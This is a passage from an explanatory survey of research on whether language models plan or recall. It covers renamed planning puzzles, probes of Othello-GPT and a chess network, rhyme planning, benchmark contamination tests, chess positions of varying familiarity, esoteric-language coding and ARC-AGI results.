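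Gemini's written reasoning often identified a renamed puzzle from its structure, for example as a box-pushing game, so it may have recalled a method learned under the usual names. This happened in four of the eight domains. The total for those four fell from 104 to 97 when the names changed. In the other four, where the model never identified the puzzle, the total fell from 141 to 134. Recognition therefore seems to explain little of the success with random names.

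The plans were also long. One valid plan from GPT-5 had 1,729 steps, which would be practically impossible with an error rate of 1% per step. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed the Apple results as the product of a quirk in how developers trained older models. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, but gave no scores. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, still reports limits as the puzzles grow. Kambhampati thinks newer models have raised the limit, but unevenly.

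The results also vary with the kind of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every spanner-collecting problem, where the same actions repeat, but only 15 of 45 box-pushing problems, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. It solved 16 rover problems, and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. In Blocksworld it often used the rule of unstacking everything first. So part of its success comes from finding a rule that makes comparing possible futures unnecessary, and it does less well where such a rule is harder to find.

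One set of 2026 scores seems to point the other way, but is probably misleading. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without outside help, and GPT-5.4 only 33.3%. Across four PlanBench domains, GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%, far below the older and smaller GPT-5-mini at about 77%. Another language model graded the plans, and its scores for the same answers could vary by several points between runs. That variation is too small to explain the gap, which more likely reflects how GPT-5.4 was run than how well it can plan.

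Together, the behavioural results rule out the possibility that the best models use only a simple lookup table, and they refute the prediction that unfamiliar names would make these models fail. They cannot show whether a model compares future states, so researchers have looked inside smaller networks to find out.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

A probe can show that a network's internal activity contains information, such as the contents of a square on a board, but not that the network uses it. To test that, researchers change the activity so that the probe gives a different reading, then check whether the output changes to match.

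In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues used both methods on Othello-GPT, a small language model they trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. The training data listed the moves in each game, such as "C5, D6", but gave no information about the rules or the shape of the board. In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time.

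To test whether the model was recalling whole games, they removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games, and retrained the model. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe was wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time at the seventh of the model's eight layers, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network. When they adjusted the model's activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, the model's predicted moves shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board.

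The linear probe failed because it was trained to predict whether a disc was black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that a linear probe works well if it is trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello test with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

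Othello-GPT represents the current board, though, not future positions. It was trained on random moves, so nothing in its training favoured one legal move over another. A planner needs such a representation, but a system can have one without planning.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Looking ahead helps a network choose good chess moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines the network with a search through possible moves. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that picks a move from a position in a single pass. With the search removed, it still reached a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

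They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning first move. To focus on positions where look-ahead was likely, they kept only the 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, so a player who looked only at the first move would see just the loss of the knight.

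Leela has a separate internal representation for each square, so Jenner and colleagues could look for the rook's future move in the representation of h4. They made a small change to the position that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing its activity on one square with that square's activity from the changed position. If Leela's choice depended on information held at that square, the winning move should become less likely.

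In the tenth of 15 layers, doing this on the square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Doing the same on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square that had been changed, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

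Some of this information reaches the first move through one part of the network's attention, which often copies information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. This copying uses a single number among about 1.5 million. Setting that number to zero lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, which is like a fall in probability from 50% to below 18%. Other parts of the network follow the moves of particular pieces, and seem to compute which moves a knight or rook could make from a square it has not yet reached.

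A simple probe could read the player's own next move, two turns ahead, with 92% accuracy. That figure applies only to positions where Leela had found a single best line, so we should not expect the same accuracy in ordinary games.

This is good evidence that a network can represent future moves and use them to choose its current move. It does not yet prove planning by the strict definition, because Jenner and colleagues found the line that Leela went on to choose but did not show that Leela had compared it with others. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent does not capture on the square of the first move, so parts of the network may specialise in sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences can override look-ahead in a chess network.

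In the same year Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how the chess engine Stockfish would evaluate moves. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, without any search program. The absence of a search program leaves open what the network itself has learned to compute. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside Leela's network, which also has no search program around it, so the transformer's rating does not prove, as some readers thought, that strong chess needs no planning.

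### Boxes and rhymes

In the box-pushing game Sokoban, a short-sighted move can make a level unsolvable, because the player cannot pull a box back out of a corner. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning method. Its network can run for several steps before each move. Using linear probes on the network's activity, the researchers could predict, for many squares, which way the agent would later push a box off that square. These predictions formed a route before the agent set out, and the route grew both forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets. By altering the activity to represent another route, the researchers could often make the agent take it.

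The Sokoban agent also solved more levels when it had extra computing steps before its first move. Extra steps would help a search but not a lookup table. This makes the agent the more convincing example of planning, since researchers could watch its plan form and improve, and could also change it.

Language models can also prepare for a later word. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". Before it wrote any of that line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", although it didn't rhyme. The same kind of substitution worked in about 70% of 25 tests on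 other poems.

In the rhyme result, the model represented two possible endings at once, which the chess result does not show. However, the model looked only a few words ahead, and it must have seen a great many rhyming couplets. That does not mean it was recalling a line, because it composed a suitable one for an ending that the researchers had chosen.

### Good answers without one method

Other networks do well with less orderly methods. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced how several language models, including Llama 3, answer short arithmetic questions. They found many units that each respond to a simple pattern and make the matching answers more likely. For 23 + 31, for example, some units might raise the scores of answers between 50 and 60, and others the scores of answers that end in 4, so only 54 is raised by both. Combinations of such units explained most of the models' accuracy.

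Unlike a lookup table, this method can answer sums the model has never seen, as long as enough of the patterns apply. But it is not a single algorithm like the one that performs modular addition by rotating angles, and we expect it to fail unevenly on longer numbers, for which the model has fewer suitable patterns.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in 2024, in transformers trained on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always gave legal turns and reached the destination, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from their directions contained many streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed about 1% of the streets to force detours, the share of valid routes in one model fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. Models trained on random wandering handled detours better than those trained on efficient routes, presumably because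 their training data included more unusual positions.

A driver with a correct map would plan another route. The taxi models had learned enough about the city to continue normal journeys, but what they had learned did not form one consistent map, and their almost perfect scores on ordinary routes did not reveal this. The Othello result is open to the same doubt, because a model may handle some positions inconsistently even when a probe reads most squares correctly.

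### Local plans and written search

Neural networks can plan, but their planning can be confined to the domain in which training made it useful. Leela represents future moves on the squares of a chessboard, using parts that follow the movements of chess pieces. The Sokoban agent forms routes for boxes on a grid. These experiments give no evidence that either network could plan a delivery round, and neither can take the problem as input.

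Large language models cover many more domains, and the same model may plan in one and rely on heuristics in another. We can therefore infer little from the rhyme experiment about how a model schedules a project. Even within Corrêa and colleagues' tests, the model that solved every spanner problem failed to solve two thirds of the box-pushing problems.

Written reasoning can let a network do more than it could in a single pass, because each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out. A model that writes can record a state, try a move, read the result and try another. Shojaee and colleagues saw something like this in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on puzzles of medium difficulty, where wrong partial solutions mostly came before correct ones. The model also did better on these puzzles with written reasoning than without it, even when both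 versions could produce the same total amount of text.

Models write more when the names in a problem are unfamiliar. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the open model QwQ-32B typically needed 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem, much more than for the ordinary version. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote more when Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, and sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000 tokens. This suggests that the models were working out something they could have got from familiar names with little reasoning.

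The text does not necessarily describe that work accurately. Quanta Magazine describes experiments in which Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text without hurting performance on a formal task. In other research, between 30% and 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. These findings are a good reason not to treat a sensible-looking chain of thought as proof of planning. They are weaker evidence that the writing is useless, because the remaining steps did affect the answers and a long plan requires a model to keep track of much more than a short mathematics answer does.

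Researchers could test this with an intervention like the one on Othello-GPT. They could stop a model partway through a long Blocksworld problem, change the position of one block in its written reasoning, and let it continue. If its later moves suit the altered arrangement, the model is planning from the state it wrote down. If it still produces a correct plan for the original arrangement without noting the change, the written state did not determine its moves.

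## From 2023: separating recall from skill in benchmark scores

A held-out test works only if its cases stay out of the training data. Developers can rarely guarantee this for a language model trained on much of the web, because most benchmark questions are public. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, can raise a model's score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

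Contamination often happens by accident, because web pages copy and discuss benchmark questions. Outsiders can check for it in Olmo 3, because its makers publish the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found that the model's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle benchmark. The Olmo team, which reports scores on ZebraLogic, has since fixed the error.

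### Searching for overlapping text

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for text that also appears in the test. For GPT-3, OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words, and for GPT-4, shared runs of 50 characters. These searches miss questions that have been reworded.

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, their term for training examples that pose the same task as a test question in different words or supply the method for solving it. They searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data for the texts closest in meaning to each question, then had a language model judge the matches. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

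The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate was an ordinary function that does this. Any large collection of code contains such functions, and learning from them is part of learning to program.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions, then tested it on both halves. The table gives the results for MBPP and for HumanEval, another set of Python problems, included to check whether the gains spread.

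| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, duplicated half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Exact copies mostly taught the model the answers to those exercises. Reworded duplicates helped about as much on exercises the model had not practised as on those it had, and even more on HumanEval, so their effect on code was not just recall.

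On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, both kinds of duplicate raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, while accuracy on a related test stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test, so a modest improvement in general reasoning might not have shown up.

They also tried a more realistic level of contamination, with four duplicates of each practised question among 10,000 training examples. This raised accuracy on unpractised MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points in three models. However, they based this level on their estimate for MBPP, and they found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment therefore estimates how much contamination could raise scores, but it doesn't measure how much it has inflated any published score.

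### Guessing hidden answer options

When a model's training data are secret, testers can check whether it can reproduce details of the test that it should not have seen. They show it a multiple-choice question and the right answer, hide one of the wrong options and ask for the missing text. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models this way on 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2% of the time, and at least half of its words 45.8% of the time. They also restored a word missing from the question 47.4% of the time.

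Reddy and Karmakar conclude that the models have memorised most of the questions, but some hidden text is easy to guess. If the visible options are "rises", "falls" and "stays the same", a model might well guess "cannot be determined" without having seen the question. Testing the models on questions written after their training would show how often this happens. Cooper and colleagues used later books in a similar way to check for memorised passages, but Reddy and Karmakar compared the models only with random guessing. Their test can also miss contamination, because a model may benefit from having seen a question in training even if it cannot reproduce it word for word.

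Their estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores is not a measurement. They found 13.8% of the questions, with answers, through a web search, then multiplied this share by the average accuracy and a fixed factor of 0.4:

$$0.138 \times 0.74 \times 0.4 \approx 0.04$$

They also reworded 100 questions to describe key subjects indirectly. Accuracy then fell by 7.0 points when averaged over models but 11.5 when averaged over subjects, although the two figures should nearly agree. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, lost no accuracy, so its choice of wording may explain some of the other models' losses.

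### Comparing problems by date

A model cannot have trained on problems first published after its training data ended, so testers can compare its scores on problems from before and after that cutoff. LiveCodeBench supports this for programming by continually adding new problems.

A lower score on the later problems could also mean that they are harder. Suppose a model scores 60% on problems from before its training cutoff and 48% on later ones. An older model, whose training ended before anyone published either set, scores 40% and 34%. The older model's 6-point drop cannot come from contamination, so about 6 points of the newer model's 12-point drop probably reflect difficulty.

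Equal scores on problems from before and after a model's training cutoff do not rule out recall, because a new problem may be an old one in different words. Cutoff dates can also be misleading, since developers may add recent material in later stages of training. Training a model only on old text avoids the uncertainty about cutoff dates.

### Writing an equivalent test

Testers can also write new questions to match an old benchmark. GSM8k, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains about 8,500 school word problems. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

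They took care to make the new problems as hard as the old ones, since matching difficulty had been the weak point of the rebuilt ImageNet test. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Two models that predate GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

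Some models were up to 8 points less accurate on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Models that gave the text of GSM8k a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems.

The best models of 2024 lost little or nothing. Zhang, Da and colleagues think this is probably because strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen them. Better filtering of the training data seems a less likely explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. Top models already scored above 95% on GSM8k by June 2024, so neither set is very useful for measuring current ones.

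### Changing names and numbers

GSM-Symbolic, by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and produced 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Mirzadeh's team tested 25 models, which generally did worse on the new versions, and took this as evidence that language models have a limited ability to reason logically.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models. Fifty versions of one problem are not fifty independent problems, so they allowed each template $i$ its own difficulty $a_i$. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, their fuller model is

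$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_i + bV + gN$$

where $V$ is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original. $N$ measures the size of the numbers, by adding up their base-10 logarithms. A problem containing 5 and 20 has a total of 2, and one containing 50 and 200 has a total of 4.

Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant change in accuracy when the analysis left out number size. The new versions tended to contain larger numbers, and the change was no longer significant in four of the eight after allowing for this. When the models wrote a program instead of calculating the answer themselves, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference. Długosz and colleagues were left with only two models for which they found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

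A non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect, since 100 original problems are too few to detect a small drop. Eight significant results are far more than the one in 20 expected by chance. Changing the names and numbers therefore did affect some models, but this is weak evidence for a general failure of reasoning. All 20 models were small, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none was recent. The renamed planning problems, on which the best model lost little of its score, are a better guide to newer systems.

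In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made increasingly strong edits to programming prompts, though none strong enough to change a person's answer. They measured the largest fall in performance from one level of editing to the next, because they expected edits to disrupt memorised answers more than general methods. Across eight open models, the fall was smaller for Defects4J, a collection of software bugs that many researchers suspect of contamination (0.2 to 0.4), than for other tests of program repair (0.5 to 0.8).

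The low figure, which Djiré and colleagues take as a sign of generalisation, can have other causes. A model that already fails on the original prompt can't do much worse on an edited one, and a model that has stored several versions of a problem may still answer correctly after the prompt is edited. A large fall is ambiguous too, because it can mean that the model never learned to solve the problem reliably.

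### Changing the rules

Changing a task's rules can make a remembered answer wrong. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave language models 11 familiar tasks under unfamiliar conditions, such as addition in base 9. The models had some success but did consistently worse than under the usual conditions.

*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses similar sums, such as 14 + 57 in base 8. The last digits add up to eleven, which is one eight plus three, so we write 3 and carry 1. The first digits and the carry add up to 7, so the answer is 73. A model that answers 71 has added in base 10.

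*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that changing the rules reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.8% to 41.2% and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 64.2% to 36.0%. The models' written reasoning often followed the familiar rule instead of the new one.

This is good evidence that a habit can override an instruction, but people also make more mistakes in base 8 than in base 10. A model may be able to add in any base and still use the one it was trained on most. The size of the drop therefore reflects both a lack of general skill and the difficulty of suppressing a habit.

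### Chess positions from familiar to random

Most of these tests compare only two conditions, familiar and changed. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used three levels of familiarity, with 500 positions in each:

- Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
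- Near positions came from ten random legal moves by each side from the normal start, and were absent from the database.
- Random positions had the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received a position as text and had to name one move, without tools. The chess engine Stockfish then estimated how much the move worsened the player's position, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The loss was capped at 1,000, which was also the penalty for an illegal move. In the table, Claude and Gemini used their lowest reasoning settings.

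| Model | Loss, familiar | Loss, near | Loss, random | Illegal moves, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 | 893 | 989 | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 514 | 849 | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 | 441 | 838 | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 | 70 | 287 | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 434 | 830 | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 207 | 729 | 51.6% |

The models gave each move in two notations. The GPT figures are based on one notation and the Claude and Gemini figures on the other, so small differences between companies' models mean little.

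Leela Chess Zero, the engine whose network can look ahead, played the same positions with two seconds for each. It made no illegal moves and had an average loss of 25. On random positions, the GPT models with little or no reasoning did no better than a program that chose legal moves at random, even when Pleiss and colleagues counted only the models' legal moves.

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on familiar patterns, that newer models improve more slowly on unfamiliar positions, and that written reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has already learned. The last two conclusions depend heavily on how we compare the scores.

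### Ratio or difference

To measure generalisation, Pleiss and colleagues divide the average loss on random positions by the average loss on familiar ones. A ratio of 1 means that a model plays both equally well. For GPT-5 with minimal and then moderate reasoning, the ratios are

$$\frac{838.03}{55.53} \approx 15.1, \qquad \frac{286.80}{9.29} \approx 30.9$$

By this measure, reasoning doubled the gap, but the difference in loss between random and familiar positions fell from 782.5 centipawns to 277.5. Reasoning reduced the loss per move by 46 centipawns on familiar positions and by 551 on random ones.

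The same choice affects how efficient reasoning looks. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random one. Pleiss and colleagues calculate that each 1,000 tokens cut the loss by 22.5% on familiar positions but 3.8% on random ones. Measured in centipawns, the reduction was larger on random positions, at about 33 per 1,000 tokens compared with 13 on familiar ones.

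I think the difference is more informative here, because the ratio becomes very large whenever a model plays familiar positions almost perfectly. Gemini lost less than Claude on all three kinds of position, yet its ratio is 52 and Claude's is 24. GPT-3.5 has a ratio of only 1.5 because it played everything badly. (Pleiss and colleagues do say that the ratio is meaningful only for models that beat random play on familiar positions, which GPT-3.5 did not.)

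The apparent slowdown in progress also depends on testing models with little reasoning. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a loss of 838 on random positions, barely below GPT-4o's 849. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's loss fell by about two thirds, to 287.

### Whether random positions are harder

Leela's average loss also varied between the kinds of position, from 4 to 54. This nearly fourteenfold increase is similar to the ratio for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Some positions in the test are evidently harder to play well, even for a strong engine. But Leela learned by playing games against itself, so random positions would be unfamiliar to it too, and its results cannot fully separate difficulty from novelty.

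Pleiss and colleagues accept that this problem applies to move quality, and put more weight on illegal moves. They argue that a player who knows the rules of chess should not break them more often when the pieces are in unusual places, because the rules are the same in every position.

But the rules are easier to break in some positions than in others. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions and only 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must end the threat to the king, which makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. On random positions, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves 21.9% of the time when in check and 0.9% of the time otherwise.

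Check does not fully explain the illegal moves. When Pleiss and colleagues left out positions with a check, illegal moves were still more common on random positions than on near ones, rising from 32.7% to 51.7% for GPT-4o. Claude's rate on random positions was 72.0%, but 200 of its 500 answers hit the 1,024-token limit because it had started to reason in text, against the instructions. Without those answers, its rate was 54.3%.

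There was also no human baseline. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which players detected a particular kind of check with an error rate below 1%, even in unfamiliar notation, but that task is much simpler than finding a good move on a random board.

The study gives good evidence that, with little reasoning, these models apply the rules of chess less reliably in unfamiliar positions. Reasoning raised GPT-5's share of legal moves on random positions from 35% to 88%, so the study does not establish that reasoning works mainly by recall. Only GPT-5 was run with more than minimal reasoning, and developers have since replaced all the models tested.

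### Programming in obscure languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) changed the programming language rather than the problem, setting 80 standard exercises in five languages that hardly anyone uses. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays.

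The best models solved all 80 exercises in Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, the highest score was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 when allowed up to five attempts with error messages. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. In the least common languages, most programs did not run. An earlier summary on the *EsoLang-Bench* website gave a score of 3.8%, compared with about 90% in Python, and attributed the gap to memorised training data.

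That explanation was too simple, because the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. A good Python programmer would also struggle to sort a list in Brainfuck, even with a manual. As with the random chess positions, the unfamiliar version of the task was also harder.

Within months, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) reported different results in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. They gave models a harness for editing files, running programs any number of times and submitting each solution up to three times. Across four of the languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. The table shows how much the conditions affected GPT-5.4's scores in Brainfuck.

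| Conditions | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no tools | 2.5% |
| Up to five attempts with error messages | 6.2% |
| Full harness, but writing Brainfuck directly | 36% |
| Full harness, no restriction | 98.8% |

The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it by hand, so they could name memory cells and reuse parts that worked. JavaScript and Rust worked almost as well as Python. Nobody had told the agents to generate the code this way, and Claude Opus 4.6 switched to it during one exercise after a handwritten program failed.

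These agents found a way to turn an unfamiliar task into one they could do with a familiar skill, and they checked the results by running them. They were not recalling Brainfuck solutions. The low scores without tools showed that the models could not write correct Brainfuck from a description alone, which is a much narrower failure than being unable to program outside familiar languages.

Not every agent could do this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck exercises, and it solved no more when Sharma and colleagues described the strategy to it in words. It solved 64 when given a small library of helper code but no solved exercises. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the same library. Sonnet could use the method once it had the helper code, so it had lacked the ability to build and debug that code in an unfamiliar language.

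## Up to 2026: problems with no answer in the training data

Comparing old benchmark questions with new versions gives only an estimate of how much of a score comes from recall. Testers don't need that estimate if they know the answer was never in the training data. They can ensure this by training a model only on text too old to contain the answer, inventing new tasks, or setting problems nobody has solved.

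### A language model from 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained a 13-billion-parameter language model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. Text from that period contains no computer programs, so they used models of this kind to test whether a language model can learn to program from a few examples.

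Each prompt contained a HumanEval problem and some randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the web, though they improved slightly with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples.

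In the best example, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed "+ 5" to "− 5". Levine and colleagues say this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. That may be right, but with 100 attempts the model could easily have succeeded by luck. If one random edit in a hundred turns the encoder into the decoder, a program that made one random edit per attempt would have a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

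Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie, with the same architecture and amount of computing power but text from the web. The twin did better on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. They suspect that part of the remaining gap comes from errors in scanning old books. In a controlled experiment, training on ordinary machine transcriptions was 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

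A low programming score could therefore mean either that language models generalise poorly to a new kind of text or just that this model is weak. The web-trained models had also seen a lot of code, so the comparison mainly measures how much training on code helps. A model trained on the modern web with all code removed would be a more informative control.

It is also hard to keep later text out of the training data. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* points out that a book from 1925 may carry a preface from a 1960 edition. Levine and colleagues filtered the text for anachronisms, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This would spoil a test of whether it can predict history, but it matters less for a test of Python, because a stray preface is unlikely to contain any. The chat version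 is less suitable for either test because its training used Claude models.

Other models trained on old text include Ranke-4B, Mr. Chatterbox and Machina Mirabilis. In April 2026 talkie was the largest its makers knew of, and they planned a model at the level of GPT-3 for that summer. They also mention a much harder test, proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. The supply of old text limits this approach. Talkie's makers estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, whereas Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, was trained on 15 trillion.

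### Intelligence as efficient learning

Inventing new tasks puts no such limit on the model. The best-known tests of this kind come from François Chollet, who argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

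$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task, and experience is the information it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training cases don't provide. It is zero for a task whose test cases all appeared in training, so a lookup table gets no credit for solving one. If two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

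Each task in Chollet's original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small, hand-designed games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

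The first frontier models to play these games scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, and attributes some of the failures to the recall of games from training. The models repeatedly mistook an unfamiliar game for a familiar one, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions on rules that did not apply.

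Models could also pass a level without understanding it. In one game, Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that a click teleported the active character. The first level was consistent with both this belief and the true rule, and Opus 4.7 finished it in 37 actions. The second level required it to push shapes into matching places, and it never recovered.

Six months later, the best models had almost perfect scores. The table shows some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

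| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

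Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored almost the same on the two older tests but 70 points apart on the new one. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the models were run. But a high score on one set of invented tasks is evidently a poor guide to performance on the next set, especially once developers have had years to prepare for the older tests.

### What the harness adds

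GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

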